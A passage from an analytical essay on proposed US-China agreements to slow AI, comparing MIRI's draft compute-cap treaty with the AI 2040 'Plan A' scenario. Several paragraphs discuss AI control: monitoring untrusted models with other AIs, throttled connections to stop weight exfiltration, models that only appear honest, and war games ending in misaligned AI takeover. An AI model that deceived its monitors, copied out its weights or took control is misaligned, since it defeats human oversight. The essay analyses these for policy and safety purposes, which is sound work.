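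Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident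 channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to take part in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

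None of these steps limits the training of AI, and influential people in both countries oppose a limit. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected the American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, saying "Development is paramount". In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders is campaigning for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, but the president does not want new rules. A binding agreement in the next year or so therefore looks unlikely. An alert channel and shared testing methods would still help anyone who later had to enforce such an agreement.

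### What Americans tell pollsters

American voters have been more willing than their government to slow AI down. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told more than 20,000 adults about the Future of Life Institute's letter and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which 69 per cent supported and 13 per cent opposed. Rethink Priorities, a research group, worded its question differently that month and estimated 51 per cent support and 25 per cent opposition. Support seems to depend a good deal on the wording, though the samples also differed.

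Shortly before the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey that asked 2,000 American adults how developers should proceed with superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent said either that nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever build it, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions.

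YouGov's question did not cover the drawbacks of a pause or whether the United States should pause if China did not. Politicians would have to settle both issues before signing an agreement. All three polls also predate the events of 2026. Berkowitz reports that by September of that year, data centres were unpopular and members of Congress thought cracking down on AI would win votes.

### A company's delay and a treaty

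Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes, and its competitors never had to join. It keeps its staff, chips and customers while it waits. During a ten-year pause, AI companies would have to rely on their existing models for revenue, and many would lobby to end the pause early.

Amodei argues that if China does not take part, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The November essay puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A 15 per cent cap in the United States alone could use up the whole lead. Amodei wants to extend it by restricting China's access to chips, and supports three bills for this purpose, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But tighter export controls may make China less willing to sign an agreement.

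Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years, which only an international agreement could provide. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

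Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles. It gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Evaluators working inside American companies might help verify this, but the Chinese government would have to trust them or send its own.

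## A strict halt: the treaty drafted at MIRI

The delays that AI companies announced in 2026 bind only those companies. A treaty could bind everyone, and researchers have drafted two in enough detail to show what governments would have to do.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed that states prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those trained with more than 10²¹. The prohibition covered developing, possessing and using such systems, and it applied to armies as well as companies. Governments would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own later draft treaty. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and Miotti expected them to lower it as training methods improved.

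Miotti left most of the enforcement for later. States would report their own large chip clusters and negotiate in good faith about an agency to inspect them. The companion paper *Taking control* (2023) proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom start with domestic caps and that the first country to adopt one then draft the global treaty, but neither adopted a cap.

Two years later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) added the missing enforcement details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their agreement has fifteen articles, and they present its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

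### What developers could still do

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Running existing models | Allowed, whatever their size |
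| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at monitored sites |

People would keep the best AI available when the agreement took effect, but new general-purpose models would be much weaker. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more compute than that by mid-2025, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

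MIRI would prefer to limit what AI can do, but a dangerous model would already exist by the time anyone could test it, so the treaty limits computation instead. Because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, MIRI set the limit well below the frontier, though it still calls this a gamble.

Anyone planning a monitored run would hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods from an approved list. An international technical body could then examine the model during training and stop the run if it showed worrying abilities.

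### Finding and watching the chips

Governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips, and the owners of small clusters could keep using theirs remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 running at half its peak speed, in a low-precision format, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them therefore need

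10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the monitoring level. The banned level is a hundred times higher and would take them two years.

Officials could look for the clusters by searching sales records, interviewing data-centre technicians and investigating smuggling. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips or more to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 could be very difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16.

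Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. There they could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Slow cables between chips would hinder training, which requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not establish what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

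### Two governments in charge

An executive council, initially with only the United States and China as members, would run the agreement by consensus. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Each government could therefore prevent the other from loosening the agreement, but also from adapting it to new methods.

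A member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project inside or outside the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project or bomb the data centre. Members would promise in advance not to retaliate against such measured action. The United States and China seem very unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on their own soil, so the clause would probably matter more when the target is a smaller country.

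The agreement has no end date. A member could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, the same grounds as in the ABM Treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, a condition that goes beyond the historical precedents the authors found.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, like the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Negotiations on training limits come in the third stage.

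### Why the halt extends to research

Under the MIRI draft, governments would ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here.

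The treaty's drafters estimate that steady improvement in algorithms cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Progress also sometimes jumps. The Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, nearly two years' progress at once, and a similar jump during a halt might come with little warning. Somebody might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips, in which case controls on chips would achieve little.

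The steady improvement is enough to undermine a fixed cap. After *t* years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP gives the same capability as a run of 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP with the methods known at the signing. The table expresses everything in FLOP at those original methods. It adds two machines that inspectors would not be watching, each running for a year: the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, and a home computer with a fifth of an H100's speed. (MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times most consumer hardware.)

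| Years after signing | Efficiency gain | Largest legal run | 16 H100s for a year | Home computer for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |

After five years, both a legal training run and a run on 16 chips in somebody's garage would match a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of signing, which is about the scale of the largest runs in 2025. A home computer would reach that level after about nine years, though in practice it would probably take longer because home computers have too little memory to train very large models efficiently.

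The parties could cut the cap to a third of its level every year, but to keep the same margin of safety they would have to lower the size limit on unmonitored clusters at the same rate. That limit would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and less than 1 after three. After roughly four years, it would match the computing power of a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

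### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

Most newer estimates are similar. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and estimates about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares these two figures with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of ability, reports rates that are higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

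The outlier is MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the least computation any model has used to reach a given level of ability, and its headline figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels. If progress were 60-fold a year, a home computer could match the largest runs of 2025 in less than two and a half years. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and warns that controls on computation would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

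Threefold is therefore a reasonable, perhaps low, estimate of the recent rate, but the rate might fall under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains in larger runs, so developers who could not scale up might get much less out of such discoveries. But AI now does part of the research, which could keep the rate high even if few people worked on it.

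### Whether inspectors could check a research ban

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. Tracking chips helps less with research than with training. Developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

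But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a bigger cluster. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors could search its code for unfamiliar methods. This check would not work if the group had its own large data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best way to find such projects. Rewards could encourage people to come forward, as in American finance, where the regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, a program could screen all code and report only possible violations to inspectors.

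Short-notice inspections would also help, but the MIRI draft requires the executive council's consensus for each one. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own spies. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such an inspection, although nobody has ever requested one.

A ban would reduce research even without perfect inspection, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, ten years of research at 10 per cent would erode the cap only as much as one year does now. Progress would probably fall by less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and use AI for much of the work.

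AI also changes what inspectors have to look for. A secret project has needed both chips and rare experts, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands in the world, but will need only chips once AI can do the research. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and is still unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

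### Why the halt could last decades

Scher and colleagues do not know how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligence, so they want an agreement that can last as long as necessary. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or correct them by hand. Developers still fail at easier tasks, such as preventing models from cheating or from producing forbidden answers, and they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

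The drafters grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But they want the option of a longer one because alignment could take longer, and because governments would also need years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and extreme concentrations of power.

They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators in other fields reject risks hundreds of times smaller. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything, while the rest gave a lower figure. Governments would also have to weigh the dangers of the halt itself, including a possible war over enforcement.

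A shorter pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research, which is a central aim at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. This objection is serious, but their own plan has a related problem, because alignment researchers learn a good deal from experiments on new and more capable models, and a strict halt would give them few such models. Much therefore depends on whether AI can be capable enough to help with this research and still weak enough to control.

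A halt of several decades also looks ambitious given the history of arms control. The ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles each ended after about three decades, when the United States withdrew.

### Lost benefits and new powers

The MIRI drafters concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. To limit the damage, they would allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train medical models may also improve the training of general ones.

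Critics also fear the powers that governments would gain. The blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) calls an earlier MIRI paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". That paper proposed chip tracking, centralised data centres and switches for turning off hardware remotely. The post argues that officials could abuse so much central control.

The 2025 agreement contains many of the same measures and adds monitoring of people. Officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in their organisations. Penalties for banned research might include prison. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

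They reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would make abuse less likely.

This reply will persuade only people who think that superintelligence is fairly close and that the agreement would stop it. The safeguards also depend on each government respecting the law. Scher's 2026 paper acknowledges that officials could use some of the verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

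But dropping the research restrictions might not reduce surveillance. If algorithms kept improving, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers to maintain the halt, eventually including those in people's homes. Supporters of a long halt have to choose between monitoring a limited number of researchers now and a very large number of computers later.

### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

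MIRI proposes that the United States, China and their close allies use their joint control of chip production to keep countries outside the treaty from buying new chips. Those countries' old chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Member countries would get supervised access to computing power, with technical help for poorer countries. Countries outside the treaty would face import bans on their AI services. Researchers might still move abroad, and even a few could make a large difference to a small programme. MIRI's draft would offer them funded work on safer projects and have members prosecute anyone who helped a banned project elsewhere.

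MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example, since it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. MIRI hopes for at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but four countries outside that treaty have nuclear weapons. By MIRI's reasoning, one superintelligence in one such country could cause a catastrophe.

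Chips may be easier to withhold from countries outside the treaty than nuclear weapons, because no country can make the most advanced chips by itself. Withholding chips would become less effective if those countries kept improving their algorithms, although MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to catch up this way.

### Ability gained after training

A limit on training works best if a model's abilities stay fixed once training ends. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many newer models do better when they use more computation on each problem. During the halt, a company could improve an old model's results by running it longer on each problem or having many copies work together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold.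 The MIRI agreement would slow this growth by restricting research on better chips and on more efficient ways to run models.

Scher and colleagues recognised the problem in 2025. They thought their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but might not be after further delay. They were especially concerned about AI that can do AI research, because inspectors can detect training much more easily than they can tell what a finished model is working on. In August 2025 it was not clear that existing models could speed up AI development much, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that current models can.

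A halt that began in 2027 would therefore need controls on how people use AI, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid because such controls are more invasive. Scher describes programs that could scan users' questions and models' answers for signs of banned research, and chips that could run only models on an approved list. Users might disguise their research to get past the scans, and both controls work only on chips that inspectors monitor. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so a government that had copied a strong model before the halt could keep it doing research in a small hidden data centre.

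## A rising ceiling and a five-year pause: AI 2040 Plan A

MIRI's treaty would stop AI from improving, while Plan A, the other detailed plan for a US-China agreement, would let it keep improving for years, though more slowly than companies could manage on their own. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues set out Plan A in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story that ends with superintelligence in 2040.

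Plan A is a recommendation that its authors don't expect governments to adopt, but it tries to predict what would happen if they did. The authors wrote it as a story because they think most proposals for AI policy prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe, in plausible detail, how they would succeed.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
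|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI companies grow quickly but still need human programmers, and AI dominates the 2028 US election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal and halt development for about six months while they set up monitoring |
| Early 2030s | The two governments raise a shared capability ceiling in step |
| About 2035 | AI matches top human experts, and the ceiling stops rising |
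| 2040 | Researchers have solved alignment, and superintelligence follows |

Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to AI Futures Project's announcement, so Plan A delays it by ten years. Kokotajlo explains the late-2030s pause in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. When the pause begins, AI would match top human experts in almost every profession, and be cheaper and faster, but not substantially better. The authors think people could still control such systems.

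AI 2040 Plan A delays only superintelligence. Companies may run as many copies of permitted models as their chips allow. Under the plan, the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033, so transformative AI has clearly arrived by then.

### Chips, data centres and published research

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would order the few companies that design or make them to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that the companies complied. Officials would trace older chips through sales records. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that his team expects officials to find 98.5 per cent of these older chips.

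All these chips would go to data centres that both governments can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo puts the cost of the first devices at a few billion dollars and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the deal came before the equipment was ready, inspectors could visit data centres to check that the chips were cold and switched off, but then customers could not use them.

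Data centres that train AI would publish logs of their activity, so anyone could see how a company had trained its models and what values it had tried to give them. Those that serve customers would keep their activity private. Companies would keep their models' weights secret, since criminals who obtained them could remove the safeguards.

Kokotajlo wants this much openness partly because he distrusts auditors. A company could corrupt or mislead them, and if they came once a month, it could break the rules between visits. If the logs were public, rival companies would look for violations, and a president or chief executive would find it harder to make an AI secretly loyal to them. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo concedes that full openness may be the part of the plan least likely to happen.

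Publication would also let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. AI 2040 Plan A favours this because it could prevent one company or government from controlling all the best AI. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. A government that thought another was allowing something dangerous would have to persuade or threaten that government. Other countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain would join within a year or two.

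### Destroying the new computing power

Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres, which creates a hardware overhang. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence when it signs in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, that country might need only a month. If progress depends on computing power alone and computing power doubles every year, the country would have 16 times as much after four years, which would reduce a year's work to about three weeks.

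AI 2040 Plan A therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction and suggests two ways to achieve it. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize those data centres without attacking the other's home territory. The staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be captured.

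Tom Davidson objects that this would deter cheating less well than nuclear weapons deter an attack. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and with them a large part of its economy, so it might prefer to do nothing. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that a government should stand to lose a lot by attacking, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over ordinary trade disputes. But he concedes that a new American president might start racing again and that other countries might not dare to respond. As economies came to depend on AI, governments would have more to lose both by leaving the deal and by enforcing it.

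Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, companies would still need time to build the chips. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of existing ones to defeat current safety methods. He also argues that companies with plenty of chips could use the safest design even if it needed ten times as much computation.

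### What the pause is for

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. The plan is to have AI do most of the research, which raises the question of how to trust it.

At first, researchers would not trust the models at all. AI systems from other companies would watch everything a model did, and teams of people and AI would keep trying to break the defences. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that a model would need decades to copy its weights out, according to Astral Codex Ten. Meanwhile, researchers would vary the training and study how the models' behaviour changed, until they had models that seemed honest and showed no sign of secret plans.

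Nobody could prove that these models would stay honest in every situation. But Kokotajlo thinks a billion of them, working at perhaps a hundred times human speed, could plausibly find a more reliable solution within a few years. If they did not, governments could extend the pause.

According to Kokotajlo, researchers at MIRI expect the plan to fail earlier because they think officials would approve a model that only seemed honest. Kokotajlo takes this danger seriously, and "AI 2040 Plan A" describes mistakes by regulators as the most likely way for the plan to fail, especially in its first years.

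### Why the authors reject a longer halt

Alexander gives three main reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Agreements break down, as New START and the Iran deal did. A covert project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers could eventually train a dangerous model.

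The history of arms control somewhat supports the first reason, because a deal lasting from 2029 to 2040 would be shorter than any of the four treaties in which rival great powers limited their own forces.

Kokotajlo says the group's modelling suggested that the best pause would last close to ten years, though he would adjust the length as events unfolded. If he were convinced that an agreement could last for decades, he might prefer something closer to MIRI's halt, so his disagreement with MIRI is partly about politics. This also exposes a weakness in Plan A, which would extend the pause if alignment proved difficult but rejects a long halt on the expectation that agreements will decay. If alignment took thirty years, Plan A would need an agreement as durable as MIRI's treaty.

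One reader of AI Futures Project's forum announcement proposed making a long halt harder to reverse by having governments destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The reader estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give diplomats time to revive the agreement. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much larger advantage once governments had destroyed most other chips.

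### Why China might sign

The authors think China would have two reasons to sign. Its leaders might come to fear losing control of AI, and might realise that they were losing the race. Kokotajlo doubts that they believe either yet. He thinks they expect time to be on China's side, which would give them little reason to sign.

Comparing computing power suggests they would be wrong to expect this, at least for the next few years. A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* series compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

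Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia's lead in total output, which shrinks only from a little over 200-fold to about 100-fold.

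The gap between the countries is much smaller than the gap between the companies, because China also has Nvidia chips. The size of the national gap depends a good deal on American export policy. If the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

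A large American lead gives China a reason to sign but makes the deal less attractive to the United States. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would win China over by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment.

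Kokotajlo has partly answered this objection. In the scenario, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but secures a lead in computing power. He thinks Chinese spies are probably stealing the algorithms anyway. Negotiators could adjust the terms further. He still guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. Friedman's problem remains, because Washington may insist on a larger lead than Beijing would accept.

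Chip smuggling could also prevent a deal that both governments wanted. If the Chinese government did not know where all the smuggled chips in its country were, it could not prove that it had no covert project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

Another reader of the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that Xi Jinping and his inner circle would make the decision, not China as a whole, and that they might lose power under a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich. One reply was that the leaders would be in more danger if the United States built superintelligence first, but that argument is persuasive only if they expect superintelligence soon.

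### An economy that doubles every year

The growth forecast treats AI as an addition to the workforce. The human population grows by at most 1 or 2 per cent a year, but companies might double the number of AI workers once or twice a year by making more chips and robots. At first there are too few AI workers to matter much. But if they start at 1 per cent of the human workforce and double every year, they outnumber human workers after seven years, and from then on the whole economy grows at close to their rate. AI takes over desk work first and physical work later, so the forecast also depends on factories producing robots very quickly.

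In the scenario, governments find this growth too fast and limit it to about one doubling a year. They cap the number of chips and robots and let companies trade permits. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's announcement. That is an average of 70 per cent a year.

Governments also worry about unequal growth. In Alexander's example, the United States grows by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one has risen by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine. To prevent this, countries allow AI-driven growth only in special zones that all of them can monitor.

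Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037. The permits pay for a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These amounts are hard to interpret because the dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles annually grows fourfold. The rest would have to come from a larger share of output and from the way the authors adjust for rapidly falling prices. Foreigners receive a smaller dividend, which the authors predict but do not recommend.

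Kokotajlo expects people to be comfortable and bewildered. In the scenario, robots build new homes, political parties form around issues that nobody argues about today, and companies invent reliable lie detectors. Voters use the detectors on politicians, though Kokotajlo accepts that rulers might use them on everyone else. He calls the period potentially very good but also scary. Some critics see the speed of these changes as a reason to slow down much more, and Kokotajlo grants that avoiding this upheaval is an advantage of a full halt.

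Even after a full halt today, he guesses, existing models would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

### Whether regulators could slow research

Plan A relies on chips for most AI progress and tries to keep algorithms from improving quickly. Publishing discoveries helps a little, because a company has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can read at once. But a reader of the AI Futures Project announcement reports that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulators.

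The reader who suggested dismantling the chip industry doubts that they could, and imagines how they might fail. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI smoother to use, and some academics suspect that the method also makes the AI more capable. The American regulator has 200 employees and a backlog of complaints about bias and about data centres harming fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and no single step seems worth a diplomatic crisis. The reader thinks such a system could slow progress by half at most.

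Another reader wanted to go much further and criminalize spreading new AI methods. Kokotajlo replied that such a ban would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but he was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the harm. MIRI's treaty would restrict research into such methods, while Plan A would make them public and rely on governments to control the chips needed to use them.

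A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog questions whether private companies would still control AI. If American leaders believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, they might take over the companies. In that case, Plan A's dozens of competing developers might never appear, at least in the United States.

### Four other plans and the odds

The authors compare Plan A with four other courses that an American president might choose.

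| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| D | Companies race to superintelligence as fast as they can |
| C | The United States slows down by a few months, as far as its lead over China allows |
| B | The United States does the same and also sabotages Chinese AI |
| A | The United States and China make a deal and raise a shared ceiling |
| S | Countries stop developing new AI but keep using existing models |

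In the short scenarios for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let China verify US compliance. The authors prefer Plan S to all three but rank Plan A higher still, mainly because a president who abandoned Plan S after a few years would find the alignment problem almost as hard as before.

The group has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. In about two of these, however, the players cut computing power without opening up research. Alignment research made little progress, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment but the American president became a dictator. War games are weak evidence because they mostly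 show what players who accept the organisers' assumptions find plausible.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if they did, the chance of a total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent. Together these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

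The deal might also come too late. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins. Partly for this reason, he now regrets that the scenario has the United States negotiate first and regulate later. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that domestic concerns might shape each country's AI policy more than the race does, and Kokotajlo largely agrees. He would start with an American rule requiring companies to use about 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

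Kokotajlo is less worried than Amodei that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone. He expects China to gain only a little, because its companies copy so much from American ones that they would slow down too.

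## A two-country pause modelled month by month

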